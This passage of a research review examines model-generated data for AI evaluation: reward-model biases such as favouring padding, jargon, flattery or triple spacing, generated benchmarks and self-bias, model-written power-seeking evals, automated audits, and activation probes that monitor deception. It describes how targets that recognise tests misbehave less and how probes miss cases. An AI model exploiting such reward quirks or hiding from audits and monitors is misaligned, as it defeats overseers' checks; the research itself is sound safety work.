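A preference for some attribute is a fault only if people don't share it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore asked people to judge the same pairs as the reward models. They studied five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature they used 100 questions and made the pairs by double rewriting:

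1. GPT-4o answered the question.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature.
3. GPT-4o rewrote the result to remove the feature again.
4. Four reward models scored the last two versions, and three people chose the better one.

The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of people did so in 33.7%. The figures for jargon were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs across all five features. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

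Similar overall rates can hide disagreement about individual pairs. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, yet disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. On the jargon pairs, they disagreed more than half the time. If models and people had chosen independently at their own rates, they would have disagreed on about 49% of the jargon pairs, so the reward models' choices between plain and technical wording were no use for predicting people's choices.

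These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but they were measured on GPT-4o's versions of each fault. In the paper's example of the length feature, the longer version of a short sentence about exercise adds "cortisol levels" and "muscular fortification", so a person who rejects it may be objecting to the jargon. People may also notice a fault more easily when a rewriter has deliberately strengthened it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this as a reason why, for some features, people's preferences on the rewritten pairs differed from those in ordinary training data. A milder or less typical form of flattery could give a different result.

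Part of the bias probably comes from the reward models' training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two responses had a list-like structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between each feature and preference in the rewritten pairs. It averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

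They then trained the reward models further on pairs of responses in which the worse one had an added fault. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all the improvement was in jargon and vagueness, and disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. GPT-4o added the faults using the same kind of instructions as in the test, so the models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's version of a fault better than others.

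Other generated tests have found a bias in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used a small Llama model to solve school mathematics problems and then make its correct solutions wordier, raising their average length from 171 to 477 words. An older reward model chose the correct solution over an incorrect one more often when the correct one was wordy. Several newer models did so less often, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. However, the test compares originals with single rewrites, so some of the penalty could be for other changes the rewriter made.

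### A preference for certain models' style

The rewriter's style would matter less if reward models were indifferent to it. Fein and colleagues tested this on 4,800 responses to real users' prompts, written by 24 language models. For each response y to a prompt x, they computed how probable it was according to ten other language models, and compared each model m with the rest:

Δₘ = log P(y | x) per byte under m − median of the same figure under the other models

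A positive Δₘ means the response is more natural for model m than for the others. Subtracting the median removes much of the effect of text being predictable to every model, so the measure is largely separate from the typicality bias of human raters. The researchers then correlated Δₘ with the rewards from five reward models.

All five reward models favoured some styles and penalised others. The average size of the correlation was 0.08 to 0.12, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with particular language models. Squaring these figures suggests that style is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases. The effect persisted when Fein and colleagues changed the set of language models or the way they normalised the probabilities.

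A correlation cannot separate style from quality, since one family's answers may be better on some prompts. Even so, a probe set from a single generator covers only part of the range of styles, and the reward model may score that part unusually high or low. Test items that favour the model that wrote them raise a similar problem. Double rewriting cancels a fixed bonus for the rewriter's style because both versions receive it. It doesn't help if the style changes how much the attribute affects the reward model's score.

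Fein and colleagues could not measure the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because the test needs token probabilities that these companies do not provide. The untested models include GPT-4o, which wrote the pairs for both *RATE* and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

The measured change in reward depends heavily on which model rewrites the responses. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast add the same attributes to the same 4,320 responses. The resulting changes in reward correlated at only 0.51 to 0.53 between any two rewriters, so one rewriter's results accounted for about a quarter of the variation in another's. Averages over many responses were more consistent. A bias that appears with all three rewriters is more credible, but they may share habits such as correcting typos. These habits could affect the results because Wang and colleagues mostly compared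 the rewrites with the originals.

### Letting a model propose the biases

All of these tests need a list of attributes to start from. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to suggest the attributes itself. It reads two responses to the same prompt, knows which one the reward model scored higher, and proposes reasons, such as "answers the question directly before adding context". Another model then tests each reason by editing both responses:

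1. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward.
2. It removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, which should lower the reward.

A reason passes if both predictions are correct. Testing in both directions partly protects against side effects, because a rewriter that improves every response it rewrites would pass when adding a behaviour but tend to fail when removing it. He and colleagues use the passing reasons as good examples for further training.

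For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, about 45% of the trained model's explanations passed, compared with 38% of GPT-4o's and the 25% that would pass if each edit moved the reward up or down at random. More than half of the trained model's explanations therefore failed the test it was trained to pass.

An edit can also change the reward for an unintended reason. In one example, the question was why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer was muddled and seemed to say that cattle have wings. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit made the answer more direct, as intended, but also much clearer. Removing the direct opening from the better answer kept its meaning and lowered the reward by only 1.3. Two language models, one of which had written the edits, rated most edits of this kind at 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only what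 was necessary.

To look for biases, He and colleagues generated reasons for 50 response pairs and kept those that survived the editing test. They then grouped the ones that seemed unrelated to quality into six possible biases of RM-Mistral-7B:

- padding an answer with extra words
- polished or prestigious language
- repeating the user's own details
- mentioning extra uses or topics
- assertive wording
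- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

Further training against these biases raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so only about 2.5 points of the gain came from targeting the biases. The list probably contains real weaknesses, but fifty pairs can easily miss a rare one.

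### Biases that the generator would not think of

Several of the six biases are close to familiar ones. Padding is a form of length bias, polished language resembles jargon, and repeating the user's details resembles flattery. This is partly by design. GPT-4o wrote the first explanations the model learned from, and He and colleagues added Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs to its training data to cover more known tricks. They report that the three reasons for one pair of responses are rarely near-duplicates, but that check cannot show whether the model repeats the same reasons across pairs, or which reasons it never proposes.

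Wang and colleagues tried to make the proposals less predictable. They showed a language model several responses with their scores and asked which attributes separated them, without saying that they were looking for biases in a reward model. They rewrote responses to measure the effect of each proposal, kept the most promising proposals and asked for variations. An attribute counted as a bias if it raised the reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, judged the response to be worse.

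The search found that Skywork-V2-8B often gives a higher reward to a response with three spaces between words. It reached this result by an indirect route:

| Step | Proposed attribute | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 |

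The generator proposed triple spacing even though none of the sampled responses used it, and a researcher probably wouldn't have listed it either. But the idea began with a typo in one of those responses, and without that typo the search might never have gone in this direction. The reward model also penalized the first two attributes on the way to triple spacing.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues measured how much the starting responses matter. They artificially gave a reward model a preference for one of three attributes, such as opening with "Sure" or using bulleted lists, and checked whether the generator proposed that attribute. It did so most often when some responses had the attribute and others did not, and it usually missed the attribute when nearly all or nearly none had it. The success rates are imprecise because each setting had only ten trials, but the result makes sense,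 since an attribute that never varies can't explain a difference in reward. A generator can therefore miss a bias it would otherwise find if the starting responses are too similar.

The full search tested 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, of which ten held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. They came from only a few of the topics, and Wang and colleagues expect that the search missed others.

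Reward models can also be tested without a generator. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer. They compared ten open reward models and found that these favour different values, partly because of the language models they were built from. This exhaustive search includes even unusual one-token answers, but it can't test for flattery or padding, which take more than one token.

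## Benchmarks and behavioural tests written by language models

Besides rewriting single responses, language models can write whole tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. People need months to write a good one, and strong models may soon answer most of it correctly. Researchers therefore have language models write new ones, including tests of whether a model would seek power or deceive its users.

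Some tests written by language models are too easy, as the models' tendency to write typical text would suggest, but others are harder than tests written by people. Generated benchmarks often rank models in roughly the same order as human-written ones, even when the scores are very different. A matching order is less useful for safety tests, because a developer needs to know how often a model misbehaves, not only whether it does so less than another model.

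### Two reading tests rewritten by GPT-4-Turbo

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA and DROP, which ask questions about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests understanding of negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as comparing two numbers in the passage.

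Both tests also include small edits that usually change the answer. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions, but his guitar and car survive. In the edited passage only the car survives, so he can no longer play his guitar. A model counts as consistent only if it answers every version of a question correctly, which is hard to do by relying on a shortcut.

GPT-4-Turbo followed the original crowd workers' instructions poorly, so the researchers wrote prompts that split the task into small steps. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, and further calls to a language model filtered out those that broke the rules. One researcher judged 72.8% of the final CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the final DROP questions valid.

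Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated items with human ones and judged which followed the guidelines better. They preferred the generated CondaQA question in 35.5% of pairs and the human one in 32.3%. For DROP questions, the figures were 25.0% and 18.8%. The remaining pairs were ties. Generated questions did much better when Gill and colleagues counted only pairs with a valid generated question (53.3% against 20.0% for CondaQA). That comparison favours GPT-4-Turbo because it leaves out the model's invalid questions but keeps invalid human ones. For edited DROP questions, the sixteen researchers preferred the human version more often, by 34.4% to 18.8%.

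To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept valid generated items for which at least two of three people gave the same answer. They then tested five models. The CondaQA scores are accuracies, and the DROP scores measure how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one:

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
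| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every score rose, but Llama 3.3 became less consistent on three of the four CondaQA measures. It answered all four versions of a question correctly 51.2% of the time on the human test and 36.4% on the generated one. GPT-4-Turbo and Qwen 2.5 also had drops in consistency, of at most about 3 points.

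The ranking on CondaQA also changed, with Llama 3.3 falling from first place to third and GPT-4o rising from last to first. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot reliably replace human ones even for ranking models, but their samples are too small to settle this. The accuracies on generated CondaQA questions come from only 59 questions, so each has a standard error of about 5 points, and the top three models were within 3 points of each other. On DROP, the order of the five models did not change.

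The large rise on DROP also needs correcting, because the human sample consisted of questions that other researchers had picked for editing and was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones, so the generated questions seem about as hard as ordinary ones. CondaQA does not have this problem, since o3-mini scored 72.4 on both the sample and the full human test. The CondaQA gaps, though smaller, are therefore better evidence that generated questions are easier.

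### Difficulty and variety

Gill and colleagues think the generated items were easier because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more literally. Human writers interpreted the guidelines in their own ways and sometimes added flourishes. The human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words, compared with 18 for the generated ones. The step-by-step prompts may also have made questions easier while making more of them valid. Gill and colleagues also suggest that the generated items may share patterns or lack creativity, but they did not measure variety.

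A test's difficulty and its variety are separate properties. An arithmetic test could cover every operation but use only small numbers. Its scores would be too high, and using larger numbers would fix that. A test made of fifty near-copies of one difficult division might produce low scores, but they would be weak evidence of ability in the rest of arithmetic.

Low variety makes a test easier only if the missing kinds of question are the hard ones. In CondaQA, GPT-4-Turbo may have skipped the more unusual uses of negation, or it may equally have covered them all and written an easy example of each. Asking for unusual cases would help only if it had skipped them.

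### Questions grounded in documents

Giving the generator a document makes it ask about things it might not have thought of. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, use this method:

1. Split the document into sections.
2. Have a language model list topics in each section that would make difficult questions.
3. For each topic, have it write a question, the correct answer and a justification.
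4. Give the questions, without the document, to the models under test.

They tried the method on twelve collections of passages for which people had already written questions. On each collection, they compared each tested model's accuracy on the generated multiple-choice questions with its accuracy on the human-written ones. When they mixed questions from five generators, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.74. It was 0.82 when Llama 4 Maverick wrote all the questions and 0.28 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

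GPT-4.1 mini wrote poor questions because they were so long and detailed that every tested model got nearly all of them right. Low ability does not explain its poor result, since even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, reached 0.54. The prompt had asked generators to include whatever was needed to make a question clear, and Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the extra detail steers a model towards the answer. In CondaQA the shorter questions were easier, so length alone does not reliably predict difficulty.

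The rankings of the tested models agreed better than their accuracies. With the mixed generators, the rank correlation was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions but only 0.61 for open-ended ones. Neither kind of correlation can reveal an error that affects all models equally, such as one that raises every score by 20 points.

Llama 4 Maverick had reworded most of the human questions in this comparison so that they made sense without the passage, and had invented wrong options for the multiple-choice version. This could have made the two tests more alike, although Majurski and Matuszek report almost the same results when other models did the rewording.

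Most generators' questions were about as varied as the human-written ones, judging by the average similarity between questions. GPT-4.1's questions were clear and correct but less varied. Starting each question from a different section and topic probably prevents much of the repetition that a single request would produce.

In a harder trial, Majurski and Matuszek used textbooks to imitate six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a well-known test of academic knowledge. Accuracy on the imitation and the original had a correlation of 0.78 and a rank correlation of 0.83. They checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and found 111 completely correct. They consider the method unsuitable for the strongest models, which need harder questions.

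Grounded questions can also be harder than the originals. *YourBench* (2025) imitated seven subjects from MMLU, an older test of the same kind, using a few Wikipedia pages for each. Models scored lower on the generated version but ranked in the same order by average score. Results for single subjects agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.38 across 56 model-subject pairs, so a ranking based on one generated subject test could be quite wrong.

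Models could have scored lower on the generated questions even if the material was no more unusual than in the original MMLU. They may have seen the original questions in training, which would raise their scores on those questions. Invalid questions also lower scores, and people who checked 2,000 questions that *YourBench* had generated from other documents judged only about 85% of them valid.

The same check showed a trade-off between validity and variety. People judged 96% of o3-mini's questions valid, but the questions had little variety. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, with somewhat lower validity, though DeepSeek V3 did well on both. Choosing a generator by the validity of its questions could still make the test less varied, as strict filters can with generated pictures.

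### SHELF and the transfer of rankings

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) tested whether a benchmark of generated texts ranks models the same way real texts do. It contains 62,899 documents by 25 language models, with labels from the Library of Congress, and its tasks resemble library cataloguing. For the newer documents, the software chose the subject, genre and audience independently, which produced combinations that are rare in real libraries, such as sermons about biotechnology for a professional audience.

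Most of the tested systems were small embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for searching and sorting. Bommarito ranked 24 of them by how well they identified a document's subject, then repeated the ranking on two human-written collections. The first ranking had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the ranking on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and 0.77 with the ranking on real catalogue records. The rankings on the two human-written collections had a correlation of 0.96 with each other. Three other kinds of subject task gave correlations between 0.81 and 0.95.

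Part of this agreement comes from including some weak models, which do badly on any collection. Without three of these weak models, the lowest correlation was 0.66, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.93. The rankings are therefore less dependable for choosing among good models.

Scores did not carry over from one collection to another. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.88 out of 1 when trained and tested on SHELF, 0.51 when trained and tested on the Gutenberg passages, and 0.56 when trained and tested on the catalogue records. When Bommarito trained it on SHELF and tested it on Gutenberg, it scored 0.32. Generated text is not the only cause of the drop, because a classifier trained on Gutenberg scored 0.21 on the catalogue records.

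SHELF is easy partly because its documents often include the name of their subject. That name appeared in the first 200 words of 19.1% of SHELF documents and 6.1% of Gutenberg passages. Deleting words related to a document's labels lowered average scores by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on Gutenberg, and barely changed the models' ranking. These words therefore explain only a small part of the difference in scores between SHELF and Gutenberg.

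Instructing the generator to avoid such words reduced the share of documents that repeated their topic labels from 82.2% to 4.4% for one generator. But coverage of the assigned topics also fell by 11.7 points across two generators, as scored by a judge that was not shown which prompt had produced each document. Some documents left out the topic itself as well as its name.

### Models tested on their own questions

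A benchmark may favour the model that wrote it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this with three models that wrote texts, translated one another's texts and scored the translations. They measure self-bias as

self-bias = rank a model gives itself − average rank the other models give it

Rank 1 is the best of three, so a self-bias of −0.5 means that a model ranks itself half a place higher than the others rank it. The table gives averages for translation into English from four languages with little training text: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. In the first column of results, an independent program scored the translations.

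| Model | Wrote the texts | Wrote the texts and scored the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.55 |

When a model did both jobs, it always ranked itself first. The bias from writing the texts was smaller, and it seems to come partly from their low variety. Each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara were more like one another than like the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most repetitive of each model's 200 texts with the 50 most varied. With the varied texts, self-bias shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude.

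The bias was also much smaller when the models wrote in English, which they handle better. It was at most 0.15 for translation from English into Bemba or Aymara. On general chat questions in English and Korean, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still had a bias of about 0.2 towards itself, as much as in Bemba.

For questions with a right answer, mistakes in the answer key matter more than style. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding. For each test, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of all seven. Models' relative scores were higher on their own tests than on human-written ones, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average accuracy is 60%, an advantage of 0.103 is about 6 percentage points.

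Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible causes separately:

| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

If a model calculates 7 × 8 as 54, it will put 54 in the answer key and later be marked correct for giving the same answer. Having people or other models check the key would help, but making the questions more varied would not correct the error. *Silencer* includes such a check and also mixes the generators' topics and styles. Together, these measures raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

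Two other comparisons found no clear self-preference, and in both the reference answers came from a source other than the tested model. Bommarito had four language models sort the SHELF documents by subject. Each model's accuracy on documents from its own model family was between 5.3 points lower and 2.7 points higher than its accuracy on the rest. In the study by Gill and colleagues, people supplied the reference answers. GPT-4-Turbo gained only 3 points on the CondaQA questions it had written, while GPT-4o gained 14.

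### Model-written questions about behaviour

Safety researchers have used generated tests since at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues published a large collection of model-written evaluations. One part, on risks from advanced AI, has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as seeking wealth or cooperating with other AI systems. A typical question is whether the model expects to someday check its own code without human review. People wrote about a third of the questions and an early version of Claude wrote the rest, so human-written and model-written questions can be compared within each category.

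*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 project, found that models' answers depended heavily on whether a human or a model wrote the questions. The rate of worrying answers differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. If the model-written questions were merely too easy, one would expect Haiku to choose that answer less often on them.

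Either figure may be wrong, because the project found faults in both sets of questions, including missing answer options and wrong labels. A language model gave the model-written questions an average score of 8.1 out of 10 and the human-written ones 7.2. As with CondaQA, the generated items looked better to a judge, but that did not mean they measured the same thing as the human-written ones.

The mix of topics may account for some of the gap. The project had newer models write fresh questions, and the average difference fell to 2 to 3 points, but only after the prompts included common topics from the human questions, such as the appeal of power and the American presidency. The new questions were also harder to tell apart from the human ones, with a simple classifier's accuracy falling from 99% on the old sets to 70% on the new ones. However, the human questions have their own gaps in coverage,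 so the final version of the new test leaves out these topic prompts.

The project also checks whether a question can detect the behaviour. It asks a model to give the most power-seeking answer it can, then the least power-seeking one. If the answer doesn't change, the question is probably confusing or mislabelled, or its subject makes the model refuse. This check finds faulty questions, but it doesn't reveal which kinds of question are missing from the test.

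### Scenarios for automated audits

A multiple-choice question records what a model says it would do. Audit tools released since 2025 instead put the model in a made-up situation and watch what it does. One of them, Petri, uses a language model as the auditor:

1. A researcher gives the auditor a short seed instruction that describes the kind of test.
2. The auditor invents a scenario and plays the other roles, such as the user.
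3. The model under test, called the target, responds over many turns.
4. Judge models score the transcript.

Petri 2.0 came with 181 seed instructions, so researchers who use them start from the same list of situations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used 50 of them, chosen at random, for some experiments. For tests of coding agents, it used the 12 that fitted best and 12 reworded versions. Rewording makes the results depend less on the exact phrasing, but it adds no new kinds of situation.

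Bloom, another tool from 2025, adds a stage in which a model proposes varied scenarios for a given behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) combined scenarios from Bloom, Petri and human writers, and people reviewed every generated scenario for realism before use. One hundred people with AI experience then rated the scenarios, five per scenario. The paper calls the average plausibility score of 3.86 moderate and attributes it to the inclusion of deliberate attacks, such as attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, which were not meant to look like ordinary use.

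Most realism scores come from judge models. The rubric in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) gives 10 points to a scenario with no obvious signs of a test. A scenario gets 4 to 6 points if it has convenient coincidences or vague names such as "Tech Company". Simulated software that returns suspiciously helpful results also lowers the score.

Such a rubric penalises some stock details, but it scores each transcript separately, so it cannot measure repetition. Suppose an auditor writes fifty scenarios in which an accountant discovers fraud in the company's books. Each could be plausible and score 9, yet together they would test only one kind of situation. Repetition would also reduce the effective sample size. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) scores about 20 runs for each combination of auditor, target and background material, which would be equivalent to only about 7 independent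 runs if their outcomes had a correlation of 0.1.

*ANCHOR* (2026) gives the auditor more realistic material by creating a working environment for the target, with emails, expense reports and meeting notes. The auditor first reduces the scenario to neutral facts, such as the person's job and industry. A separate language model then writes ordinary files from those facts alone. This removes clues about the purpose of the test, but the files may still be biased towards what the second model usually produces when asked for, say, an expense report.

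*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts from real sessions and has the audit continue them, so the variety comes from real users, at least at the start. A judge measures realism by comparing an audit transcript with a real one and picking the one that seems more realistic. The audit's realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the audit transcript. The study compares this rate with that of the real session from which the audit started, because some real sessions also look odd. The 30 real transcripts used for comparison include 10 with misbehaviour, so that the judge cannot treat misbehaviour as a sign of a test.

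### Recognising a test

A target that recognises a test may behave differently than in real use. The rubric in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* gives this as a reason to care about realism, and stock details are an obvious way for a target to recognise a test. *Audit tools of the trade* scores both the realism of its scenarios and the target's awareness of being tested. These scores can show whether the two are correlated, but not which detail revealed the test. To find that out, a researcher would have to present the same temptation in a stock setting and an unusual one, keep everything else the same, and compare the target's behaviour.

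It is also hard to measure whether a target recognises a test. The scan in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* looks for places where the target states its suspicion, so it would miss a target that suspects a test but doesn't say so.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a target recognises 60% of an audit's scenarios as tests, and misbehaves in 2% of those and in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real. The measured misbehaviour rate would be 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%, about half the rate in the scenarios it takes to be real. If the target voices its suspicion in half of the scenarios it recognises, removing those transcripts raises the measured rate to only 6.6%.

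## Training and testing activation probes on generated conversations

Tests before release can miss bad behaviour, so developers also monitor models in use. One cheap monitor is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and flags certain conversations, such as those in which the model deceives its user. (In this section, "probe" alone means an activation probe, not a probe input.)

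Researchers usually train activation probes on generated conversations and sometimes test them on such conversations too. The training can work well, but the tests can greatly overstate how well a probe handles kinds of conversation that were not in its training data.

### Why the examples are generated

A language model represents each token of a conversation as a list of activations. The simplest probe computes

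score = b + average over tokens of (w · x)

where x is the list of activations at one token, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled conversations. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The monitored model has already computed the activations in order to reply, so the probe adds almost no cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report accuracy comparable to that of language-model monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now uses such probes in Gemini.

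Real training examples are scarce because the behaviour a probe is meant to detect is rare. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers also lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, because the label depends on what the model believes and intends. Researchers often place a model in a fictional scenario that encourages deception, but the model may only be playing a role. A probe that does well on such examples may have learned to recognise role-play.

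### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in varied tones, lengths and languages. On further examples generated the same way, the probes had an AUC of more than 0.99. On six outside datasets, including medical records and social media posts, their average AUC was 0.916.

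Some words in the generated examples gave away their labels. A classifier that only counted words could label 88.9% of the training data correctly, using words such as "crisis" for high stakes and "delightful" or "whiskers" for low stakes. A single word could also mislead the probe. It wrongly flagged as high stakes an example in which someone had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped doing so when the researchers deleted "emergency".

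Even 0.916 may overestimate how well the probes would perform in ordinary use, because the researchers removed borderline cases from the outside datasets as well as the training data. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7.

A probe with a high AUC can also be a weak monitor. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations when its threshold was set to flag 1% of low-stakes ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, only about 4% of the conversations it flagged would be high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter before a check that takes more compute. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved its performance.

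### How many generated examples a probe needs

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) compared probes for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations from either general prompts, which gave only the concept and one example, or detailed prompts, which also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets. The evaluation used 6,462 conversations from 14 existing sets, four each for the first two concepts and six for the third. These sets are "real" only in that nobody generated them to train the probe, and some contain model-written or templated replies.

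The table gives the AUC on the evaluation sets for probes on Gemma 3 27B, averaged over the four generators, with detailed prompts:

| Concept | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Instruction | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

To compare such curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (m/n)^k)

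Here A(n) is the AUC with n training examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets its steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total improvement, so a probe that starts at 0.5 and approaches 0.9 reaches 0.7 after m examples. The median m was 22 for high-stakes and harmful replies and 164 for instructions. With k = 1 and 80 examples, a probe going from 0.5 towards 0.9 would be at about 0.81 if m were 22 but only 0.63 if m were 164. The concept and the evaluation set together accounted for 42% to 45% of the variation in log m, while the choice of generator, prompt and monitored model accounted for less than 10%.

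Instruction probes need more examples mainly because learning to detect one kind of failure to follow instructions does little to help a probe detect another. The six instruction sets include needless refusals, replies that contradict a supplied document, and replies that answer an earlier question again. A probe trained only on real examples of needless refusal performed close to chance on the other five sets. High-stakes conversations also varied in form, including medical records and requests to software agents, but training on one form largely prepared a probe for the others.

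Checkervarty measured this by training probes on only the kind of conversation in the target set, then on a mixture of all kinds. These are the median half-gain sizes:

| Concept | Generated, target kind only | Generated, all kinds | Real, target kind only | Real, all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Harmful | 7 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| Instruction | 11 | 117 | 17 | 75 |

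A few examples of one kind are enough to train a probe on that kind when the training set contains no others. Concepts differ in how well examples of one kind can replace examples of the others.

More generated examples could not make up for all the differences from real ones. The fitted curves approached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 with real examples of the target kind, but with generated examples of the same kind they levelled off at a median of 0.84 for instructions and about 0.95 for the other two concepts. More data from a general prompt could even lower the AUC, which fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590 for the instruction probe trained on Llama 3.3 70B's conversations.

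### Transfer looks better on generated conversations

Checkervarty also trained a probe on one kind of conversation and tested it on the other kinds. The table gives the median AUC for each combination of training and test data:

| Training data | Test data | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Generated | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Real | Real, development sets | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
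| Generated | Real, evaluation sets | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Real | Real, evaluation sets | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The first two rows rank the concepts in the same order, but transfer looks much better with the generated conversations. With real conversations, an instruction probe is not far above chance on new kinds of failure, but a researcher who saw only the first row would conclude that it transfers fairly well.

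Most of the problem comes from the test data. The third row uses the same probes as the first but tests them on real conversations, and their AUC is 0.13 to 0.18 lower. Training the probes on real conversations instead of generated ones, as in the last row, raises the AUC by 0.07 for high-stakes conversations, hardly changes it for harmful replies and slightly lowers it for instructions.

The overstatement also affects how much data a researcher would collect. For a concept with K kinds of conversation and a transfer AUC of T, Checkervarty estimates how many times more examples a mixed set needs than a set of the target kind alone:

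multiplier = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For instructions, which have six kinds, this gives 3.0 examples using the T of 0.80 from generated conversations and 5.1 using the T of 0.59 from real ones. The measured median on real conversations was 4.7. A researcher relying on the generated estimate would have had too few examples, but would still have seen that instructions need more than the other concepts.

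### Other explanations for the gap

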